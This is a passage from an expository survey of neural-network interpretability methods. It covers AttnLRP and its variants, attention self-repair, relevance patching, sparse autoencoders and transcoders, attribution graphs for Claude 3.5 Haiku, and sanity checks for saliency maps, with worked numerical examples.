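Suppose the scores are 2 and 0, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and only the first weight has relevance, equal to 1. The first score gets 2 · (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets 0. The other 0.76 goes to a constant term. Achtibat and colleagues consider this correct, because the softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when all the scores are 0, and that part of the weights doesn't come from the scores. In their preliminary experiments, most ways of forcing strict conservation made the calculation unstable.

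For normalization, they derive the same rule as Ali and colleagues, but from deep Taylor decomposition with a root at zero. They use the gamma rule only in vision transformers, where the maps were visibly noisy.

To evaluate AttnLRP, they removed parts of the input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two output curves. They ran this test on a vision transformer with ImageNet photographs and on LLaMa 2-7b with movie reviews and Wikipedia text. They also measured how plausible the explanations were for question answering with Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL. They report that AttnLRP outperformed the existing methods, including ones that repeatedly alter the input.

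Edin and colleagues tested AttnLRP while developing a competing method, which makes their results a useful check. They removed the tokens that each method scored highest and measured how much the model's prediction suffered. AttnLRP did better than gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT in 29 of 30 combinations of five language models and six datasets. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, AttnLRP scored 0.66 and the best of the other three scored 0.26.

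AttnLRP also assigns a relevance score to every hidden neuron. Achtibat and colleagues studied a neuron in the language model Phi-1.5 that is most active on sentences about cold, and found that its output weights raise the scores of tokens for ice, cold places and winter sports. They could also change a model's output from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by switching off one relevant neuron and activating others. As with the source tag on the horse pictures, this intervention is better evidence than the relevance scores alone.

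### Relevance for a token's position

A transformer without position information would treat its input as an unordered set of tokens. Some models therefore add a position vector to each token's vector, while many recent ones rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier LRP methods gave positions no relevance of their own.

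If a token's vector contributes 3 to a number and the position vector contributes 1, a relevance of 4 should be split into 3 for the token and 1 for the position. A map that reports only the token's 3 omits the position's share. For rotated queries and keys, Bakish and colleagues extend the AttnLRP rules to the rotation and record positional relevance separately at each layer. They add the positive parts of these positional scores to those of the token, so each token still has a single score.

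Including positional relevance mostly produced small gains for language models. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3-8B, it raised AttnLRP's area under the restoration curve from 0.365 to 0.377, and on Wikipedia text from 0.559 to 0.562. Surprisingly, positional relevance alone reached 0.374 on the multiple-choice questions. In vision transformers, including it always helped when the test started with the least relevant patches, but made half of the results slightly worse when the test started with the most relevant.

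Much of the improvement seems to depend on how the method combines scores across layers. Without this step, the result for LLaMa 2-7B on movie reviews fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. The method keeps only the positive parts of the scores, which prevents contributions in different layers from cancelling. However, the final scores then need not add up to the output, even though the paper's argument against earlier methods relies partly on this property, called conservation.

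### The dispute over leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one token at a time and measures the change in the output. It needs a separate run for every token, so a method that predicted its results in one backward pass would be useful. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that AttnLRP predicts them poorly, for two reasons.

One problem with dividing relevance equally between the factors of a product is that the result depends on the order of multiplication. Suppose the output is x1 · x2 · x3 and the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24. If the network multiplies x1 by x2 first, the rule assigns 12 to x3 and 6 to each of the others. If it multiplies x2 by x3 first, x1 gets the 12. Both networks compute the same function, so the rule violates implementation invariance. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in either order.

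They confirmed this with two small image classifiers that had the same weights but multiplied queries, keys and values in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two classifiers correlated at 0.79. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both, but those scores correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method can be unaffected by the order of multiplication and still disagree with leave-one-out. The classifiers had no softmax in their attention. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this reordering, so the experiment doesn't show how much the problem matters there.

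The other reason is that when all the scores entering the softmax are large and similar, the weights are nearly equal, and the slope at that point is a poor guide to what happens if a token disappears. You et al. compared AttnLRP with Ali et al.'s frozen weights on BERT, an older language model, using movie-review sentences (SST) and longer reviews (IMDB). The last two columns below show how much better the output holds up after removing the least relevant tokens first than after removing the most relevant first. Higher values are better.

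| Method | Agreement with leave-one-out, SST | Agreement, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Skipping the softmax clearly improves agreement with leave-one-out on the short sentences but hardly matters on the long reviews. The improvement comes mainly from the middle and later layers. In the removal test, each LRP method does best on one dataset, and both outperform leave-one-out. This weakens the case for treating leave-one-out as the correct answer, because measuring each token's effect alone is evidently not the best way to predict the effect of removing several.

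### Attention self-repair

Edin and colleagues describe a mechanism, which they call attention self-repair, that could cause this kind of discrepancy. Suppose an attention head gives weight 0.5 to each of two tokens with value 1, and weight 0 to a third token with value 0. The output is 1. If either of the first two tokens' attention scores is removed, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Removing both scores makes the output 0.

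The gradient has the same blind spot. If g_j is the slope of the model's output with respect to weight s_j, the slope with respect to the score a_j is

∂z/∂a_j = s_j · Σ_{k≠j} s_k · (g_j − g_k)

The difference is zero for tokens with equal values, and the weight s_k is close to zero for any other token. AttnLRP's softmax rule multiplies each score by a slope of this form, so it would also give the two scores in the example no relevance.

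GIM ("Gradient Interaction Modifications") flattens the attention weights on the backward pass by recomputing the softmax at a temperature of 2. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the formula gives a slope of about 0.01 for the first score. Flattening changes the weights to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, which raises the slope to about 0.04. GIM also freezes the normalization divisors and uses the half rule for products.

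Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. On a public benchmark for finding the connections in a language model that carry out a task, GIM outscored the best rival tested on every task, averaging 2.13 to the rival's 1.56. Plain gradients averaged 0.93. On the benchmark's other measure, GIM scored about the same as a method based on Integrated Gradients.

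The two borrowed rules, the half rule and frozen normalization, seem to explain more of this than the new softmax step does. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, removing the softmax step lowered the token-removal score only from 0.69 to 0.68, while removing the half rule lowered it to 0.45 and unfreezing normalization to 0.36. The borrowed rules were also more important in most of the other combinations.

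GIM also assumes that a change always affects all the competing attention scores together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false and that the right method depends on the question. If the question is what happens when only one score changes, that score's individual effect is the right measure, even if it is zero.

### Relevance patching

The same rules can also approximate activation patching, which needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that uses the gradient. If n is a component's activation and L is some measure of the output, it estimates the effect of a patch as

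(n_patch − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects for all components. In the small network, patching h2 from the run on (1, 2) into the run on (2, 1) lowers h2 by 1. The slope of y with respect to h2 is −1, so the estimate is that y rises by 1, which is exactly right. But replacing x1 with 0 lowers y by 1, while the estimate is 0, because the change in x1 is −2 and the slope is 0.

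Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the slope with an LRP coefficient, which is the component's relevance divided by its activation. Under the basic rule, this coefficient equals the slope in the small network, so RelP would produce the same error for x1. Its advantage in transformers must come from the other LRP rules.

The normalized version of the network shows how they can help. Replacing the input (2, 1) with (1, 2) raises the output by 0.63. The ordinary gradient predicts a rise of 1.52. Freezing the divisor gives a prediction of 1.26, which is closer because the divisor is 1.58 for both inputs. The remaining error comes from the ReLU.

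Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on sentences such as "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". They made 100 pairs of prompts, swapping the two people's roles in the second prompt of each pair, and measured the difference between the logits of the two names. For eight language models, they calculated how well each fast method's estimates correlated with the results of activation patching. In each cell below, the first number is for attribution patching and the second is for RelP.

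| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
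| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

For MLP outputs, RelP was much more accurate than the gradient in several models, especially GPT-2 Large, where the gradient's estimates were almost unrelated to the true effects. For attention outputs, the gradient was already accurate in six of the eight models, so RelP had little room to improve on it, and in GPT-2 Small RelP did slightly worse. RelP used no special rule for attention in this experiment. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, it differed from the gradient only in freezing the normalization divisors and applying the identity rule, so these two changes account for the whole improvement there.

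RelP was least accurate in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. One model is not enough to show that the method gets worse with size, but the high correlations in small models may not hold in much larger ones. The experiment also used a single, very regular task.

In a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to select important dictionary features in Pythia-70M. These features preserved about as much of the model's performance as those chosen with Integrated Gradients, which needed ten integration steps. Arora and colleagues later used RelP to score single neurons instead of dictionary features.

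## Sparse dictionaries: finding better units first

LRP and gradient methods can score any hidden unit, but the investigator has to choose the unit, and usually chooses a neuron. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, argue that neurons are often the wrong choice. In a small language model they studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website). An optimized input for this neuron would show one of these four things or a confusing mixture. A relevance score for the neuron could be correct without showing which of the four the model had used.

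Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and a unit monosemantic if it responds to only one. Sparse dictionary methods look for monosemantic units first, then use them to explain the network. Polysemantic neurons are less of a problem for heatmaps over pixels or words, because those heatmaps score parts of the input rather than neurons. But describing the steps between input and output requires units that can be interpreted.

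### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition would explain why neurons mix features. Suppose a network has to represent three features, A, B and C, with only two numbers. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

| Active feature | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each coordinate mixes features. The first goes up with A and down with B or C, and the second goes up with B and down with C. A dictionary with one entry for each feature's direction separates them. Each feature's score is the dot product of the activations and its direction. If only A is active, the scores are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU then changes the negative scores to 0, which recovers the original feature values of 1, 0 and 0.

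This works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. If A and B are both active, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the dictionary outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the dictionary outputs 0 for each.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. Their networks squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then try to recover it:

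x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions, and b is a bias. In the example above, b is 0 and WᵀW has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on usually active features kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon overlap positively, so a ReLU alone cannot remove the interference, but a negative bias can push small overlaps below zero.

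Real networks have far more dimensions than the toy model, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network may in effect simulate a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. But they say it is very unclear how much of the toy result carries over to real networks.

A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-or-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. The average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training pushes the neuron toward firing for two. A dictionary couldn't separate those two features, because the neuron responds identically to both.

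### How a sparse autoencoder learns its entries

In the toy example we know the directions. In a real network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to learn them from activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations:

f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

The decoder then rebuilds x by adding up the feature directions d_i, each of length 1, in proportion to those activations:

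x̂ = b_d + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

W_e contains the encoder's weights, and b_e and b_d are biases. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, keeps total activity low, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the L1 penalty, an SAE with more entries than neurons could copy the neurons.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries, and most of the detailed analysis concerns one with 4,096. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues independently tried the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

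More powerful algorithms than SAEs exist for finding sparse dictionaries, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so the model can plausibly use the features the encoder finds. SAE training also ignores the features' effects on the model's output, so those effects can serve as a separate check. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a single measure of SAE quality but did not find a satisfactory one.

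The L1 penalty makes feature activations smaller than they should be. If a feature's activation should be 3, the loss for an activation of f is (3 − f)² + λf. This is smallest at f = 3 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the activation ends up at 2.5. Two common variants avoid this by limiting which features can be active instead of penalizing the size of their activations. TopK keeps the k largest encoder sums and sets the rest to 0. JumpReLU keeps a sum unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and otherwise sets it to 0. For sums of 5, 2 and 0.3, ReLU keeps all three, JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 keeps 5 and 2, and TopK with k = 1 keeps only 5.

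### A dictionary for the small network

At the input (2, 1), the hidden neurons of the small network have activations (3, 1). If each neuron has its own dictionary entry, the total feature activation is 4. The directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) also reconstruct the activations exactly, with feature activations of 2 and 1.41. These add up to 3.41, which gives a lower L1 penalty. An encoder can compute the two features as ReLU(h1 − h2) and ReLU(1.41 · h2).

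These features change the explanation of the output. Moving along (0.71, 0.71) raises h1 and h2 equally, so y = h1 − h2 does not change. Activation times gradient therefore gives the first feature 2 and the second 0, whereas it gave the neurons 3 and −1. The new explanation is simpler, but it no longer shows that the network computes two numbers and subtracts one from the other.

A third entry along (0.95, 0.32) could rebuild (3, 1) by itself with an activation of 3.16. This again lowers the penalty, although the entry fits only inputs where x1 is exactly twice x2. Real dictionaries also contain features that are more specific than researchers want. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found only features that each covered some of the prompts,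 and larger dictionaries seemed to make the features even narrower.

### Transcoders imitate the computation

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network but not how the network computed them. This makes it hard to trace one feature's effect on another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature typically combines a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

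A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output through a wider layer of sparsely active features. The connection between an earlier and a later feature is mostly a fixed weight, the dot product of the earlier feature's output direction and the later feature's input direction. In models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

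A transcoder can produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original's. The second version of the small network, y = 2·ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1), would be a perfect transcoder for the first on the data, and at (2, 1) it uses one active neuron instead of two. But the original computes x1 + x2, and the replacement never does. At (3, −0.5), an input outside the data, the original gives −1 and the replacement gives 0. Ameisen and colleagues raise the same concern about their own transcoders, noting that even perfect reconstruction on the training data would not guarantee that the mechanism is the same.

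### Old methods on new units

A dictionary's features come without labels, so researchers interpret them mostly by looking at the inputs that activate each feature most, as they did for neurons. In language models, they also check which output tokens the feature makes more likely. The examples can mislead. Ameisen and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, a task small enough to plot a feature's activation on all 10,000 problems. They had taken one feature to represent sums ending in 5, based on text examples alone, but the plots showed that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, a step toward computing such a sum.

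In vision, activation maximization works on a dictionary feature just as it does on a neuron. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained an SAE on the last layer before classification in ResNet-18, an image classifier, using photographs from ten classes. Optimizing an image for one feature turned random noise into circular shapes and then into objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Flovik also adapted Grad-CAM, which normally shows which regions support a class, to show where in a photograph a chosen feature is active. In a picture of a golf ball, one feature was active on the ball's surface and others on parts of the club.

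Flovik then used the features to edit the network. To suppress a feature, the method reduces the final layer's weights on each activation according to how strongly the feature's direction involves that activation. Suppressing the "church" feature changed the network's label for a photograph of a church and a golf ball from "church" to "golf ball". It also cut test accuracy on churches almost to zero and hardly affected the other classes.

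That is good evidence that the feature matters, but a weak test of whether dictionaries find better units than neurons. The layer is so close to the output that a single feature dominates each class, so removing the "church" feature comes close to removing the class. A feature for tower-like shapes, which is active on both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps, is more informative. Suppressing it hurt accuracy on petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected, a difference that an optimized image of a tower would not have revealed. Flovik suggests that the network can still recognize churches by other parts, such as steeples and stained glass.

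### From Dallas to Austin

Attribution traces how features influence one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized an association between Dallas and Austin.

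To investigate, they built an attribution graph, using the procedure of Ameisen and colleagues:

1. Replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token.
2. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's reconstruction differs from the real MLP output. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the model's output on this prompt. The errors are substantial, since the normalized reconstruction error for Haiku averages 21.7%.
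3. Freeze the attention weights and the normalization divisors at their values on this prompt, as Ali and colleagues do in LRP. Between features, the replacement is then linear.
4. Draw an edge from each active feature, token and error node to each later feature and output it affects. The edge's value is the source's activation times its weight on the target, and the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold, apart from any constant bias.
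5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a feature that promotes "Austin", the edge between them is again activation times gradient, or 4 × 0.5 = 2.

Lindsey and colleagues then named the features by hand and grouped similar ones into "supernodes". The "capital" group contains four features that respond most strongly to the exact word, one that also responds to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong, and one that responds to the word in several languages. In the diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", "capital" activates "say a capital", and both of these lead to "say Austin". The graph also contains evidence of a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

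The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested it on the real model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features, left "say a capital" mostly intact, and made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

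Some of this agreement is automatic, because their procedure holds activations in the earlier layers at values that follow the graph's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. The swap to Sacramento is the strongest result because it changes the answer in a way that a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not.

Later work supports the finding by showing the two-step route with more than one prompt, model and kind of unit. *MicroLens* (2026) replaced "Texas" with "California" in Gemma-3-4B, which again changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Instead of a sparse dictionary, it used directions that a tool called the J-lens associates with words. At the last token of the prompt, "Texas" became readable at layer 23 and "Austin" only at layer 26, which fits the proposed order. *ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers found very similar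 steps in Llama 3.1 8B. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automated the naming and grouping, and found the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 such questions. Suppressing it made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely.

### Where attribution graphs fail

The Dallas example is a favourable one. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes.

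Frozen attention causes many of the failures. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature at the tokens following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, because that step happens in the attention weights.

In other cases the error nodes hide the mechanism. The model refused a request for malware written with scrambled capitals and spelling, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names switch them off. Explaining a confident wrong answer may require knowing why the features that promote declining were inactive.

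The transcoder can also misrepresent the model's route to its answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a toy model that performed logical operations in known steps. A cross-layer transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single-step shortcuts that gave the same output, and common sparsity penalties could encourage this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. In the Dallas example, this error would tend to hide "Texas" rather than invent it, so it casts more doubt on the shortcut in the graph than on the two-step route.

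Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graphs with ablations more generally. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second feature changed when they ablated the first. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but errors grew considerably over later layers. A graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses about which features matter, but those hypotheses still need to be tested.

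### The four approaches compared

| Approach | Question it answers | Unit explained | What must be trained | Main assumption | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | What activates this unit most? | Any neuron, channel or direction | Nothing, unless it uses a learned generator | An extreme input shows what the unit responds to in general | An image |
| Saliency maps | How does the output change with each input? | One output | Nothing | Slopes at the input, or along a path from a baseline, show what matters | A score per pixel or token |
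| LRP | How much of the output does each input account for? | One output | Nothing | The rule for each layer divides relevance sensibly | A score per input and hidden unit |
| Sparse dictionaries | Which features do the activations contain, and how do they interact? | Dictionary features | An SAE or transcoder, often one per layer | Activations are sums of a few features, each with its own direction | Named features, or a graph for one prompt |

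The older methods can run directly on a trained network, whereas a dictionary needs a second round of training, which adds its own errors. Good-looking features might also come partly from the dictionary's training rather than the network's, so comparisons with randomly set dictionaries are important.

Because training a dictionary is expensive, many researchers use ones that others have already trained. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, by Deng and Jin, uses transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, a collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, to study which features tend to be active together over a million tokens of text. These transcoders have 16,384 features for each MLP layer. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have also pooled their work on attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionary features, hosts their replications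 and extensions.

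## Does the explanation depend on what the network has learned?

A network's weights hold everything it has learned. Replacing them with random numbers makes its predictions useless, so an explanation of what the network had learned should change too. If the explanation stays the same, it must describe something else, such as the image or the architecture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and other researchers have since applied the test to LRP and sparse autoencoders.

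To see how the test works, suppose we keep the small network's hidden neurons the same but change its output from y = h1 − h2 to y = 2h1 − 3h2. At (2, 1), the output is now 3.

| Method | Scores with the original output weights | Scores with the new output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 2) | (−1, 5) |
| Basic LRP rule | (0, 2) | (−2, 5) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Positive-only LRP rule | (1.33, 0.67) | (2, 1) |

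Researchers usually rescale a map, so only the proportions between its values matter. These proportions change for the gradient and the basic rule, but not for guided backpropagation or the positive-only rule, which both ignore h2 because its output weight is negative. The maps from those two methods would change if the new weights had the opposite signs, so this example is only weak evidence of the problem. In real networks, with many neurons in each layer, the signs of individual weights matter much less.

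### Randomizing image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues randomized weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they started with the top layer and worked down, computing a new map at each stage. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. They also randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact, to see which layers each method depends on. In addition to Inception v3, they tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

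"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used several measures to compare the maps from before and after the network's weights were randomized. One was rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps order the pixels, computed both with and without the scores' signs. For photographs, the paper also used SSIM ("structural similarity index"), which compares local patterns, and a measure based on the directions of edges. Unrelated random maps scored close to 0 on these measures.

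In another test, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the labels of the training images instead of the network's weights, and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels, so it can only guess on new images. An explanation of that relation should therefore differ between this network and one trained on the correct labels.

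| Method | Effect of random weights | Effect of random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map becomes more fragmented |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signed ranking disappears almost at once, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still gets positive scores |

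The results for Integrated Gradients depend on the measure. After the top layers of Inception v3 were randomized, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero when the scores kept their signs, but remained high when the signs were ignored. A person could also still make out the photographed bird in the new map. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both give a score of 0 to background pixels coded as 0, so the shape of a digit remains visible even if the gradient is random.

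Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM did worst. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray. The guided backpropagation maps for the trained network and a random one were almost impossible to tell apart, so a doctor could not have used them to check what the network had learned.

However, part of the original result came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomized. In their own tests, the maps still did not change when they randomized only the last layer. The corrected finding is therefore that guided backpropagation ignores the later layers, which make the final decision, rather than the whole network.

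### The edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. Its output closely resembled some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A person who sees the outline of a bird in a map may conclude that the network recognized the bird by its shape, even though the outline could have come from the photograph alone.

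Edges can appear in a saliency map without any learning, as in a simple network that slides one 3 × 3 filter across the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In an evenly coloured area, the ReLUs are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. This happens even with random filter weights, because it results from the convolutional architecture.

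### Why some methods lose the later layers

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, regardless of the network's decision. A simple case is a single layer of many ReLU neurons with random weights, where a neuron is active only if its weights match the input well enough to give a positive sum. Guided backpropagation adds up the weights of active neurons that receive a positive signal from above. Their random differences largely cancel, leaving their shared resemblance to the input. The ordinary gradient also includes active neurons with negative signals, and subtracting their weights removes most of that resemblance.

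Sixt and colleagues found a different cause in the case of the positive-only LRP rule. In the small network at (2, 1), h1 passes two thirds of its relevance to x1 and one third to x2, while h2 passes everything to x1. So x1 gets between 67% and 100% of the output's relevance, no matter how the output divides it between h1 and h2. Suppose a layer above had one neuron that passed half its relevance to each of h1 and h2, and another that passed three quarters to h1 and one quarter to h2. Then x1 would get 83% of the relevance from the first neuron and 75% from the second. One more layer with the same proportions would narrow the range to between 79% and 81%.

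Each layer averages the shares from the layer below, so the differences shrink. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long chain of such layers always produces the same proportions. The top of the network can then change only the overall strength or sign of the map. Fully connected layers meet the conditions. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers because each neuron connects to only a small part of the image.

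To measure this in real networks, they propagated pairs of random relevance vectors down from an upper layer and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if two vectors have the same direction. For the positive-only rule, the similarity exceeded 0.999999 in a network with only six layers. For a photograph classified by VGG-16, the rule produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", so the maps could not show why the network scored one class higher than the other.

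The problem doesn't affect every form of LRP. The basic rule passed, as expected from its equivalence to gradient times input. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 still converged, although it includes negative contributions. Larger values of α and β reduced the convergence but made the maps noisy. Using the basic rule for the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers is close to common practice. On VGG-16, the maps from this combination responded to random weights, but mainly by becoming stronger or weaker in different areas while the finer pattern stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem.

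DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, was the only other modified backpropagation method to pass. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed too, which supports their explanation. The proof doesn't cover the gamma rule, which keeps negative contributions, but the problem should return as γ grows and the rule approaches the positive-only one.

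These failures went unnoticed for several years, partly because most test photographs contain only one class of object, and a map that highlights the only object in the picture looks right for any class. Sarpong and Commey now list failing this kind of check as a typical weakness of methods that modify backpropagation. But such methods have also helped researchers find spurious correlations, as LRP did with the source tag on the horse pictures. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests a way to reconcile these findings. It argues that the maps represent the input information the network uses, rather than a score for each part of the input. If so, a map could reveal that the network uses a tag without showing which class the tag supports.

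### Objections to the test

A method can also fail the test because of the images. If a photograph contains a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object, and accurate maps of the two would look alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images containing two objects, a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit, and another learned to name the shape in the same images. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that mattered for the task and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

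This result does not necessarily contradict Sixt and colleagues. Networks trained for different tasks probably differ in their lower layers as well as their upper ones, and the output of guided backpropagation depends on the lower layers. Its output could therefore differ between the two networks without explaining why one of them classified an image as "cat" rather than "dog".

A more basic weakness of the test is that useless maps can pass it. A program that ignores the network and draws fresh random noise every time would get a perfect score, because its maps before and after randomization would be completely different. Binder and others showed in 2023 that uninformative maps easily score well. They also argued that a good map should change only partly in cascading randomization, because the lower layers keep their activations, and strongly active neurons will probably still contribute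 strongly to the output. In the small network, h1 and h2 contributed 3 and −1 before the weights changed, and 6 and −3 after. h1 contributed more both times, so an accurate explanation should keep some resemblance to the original.

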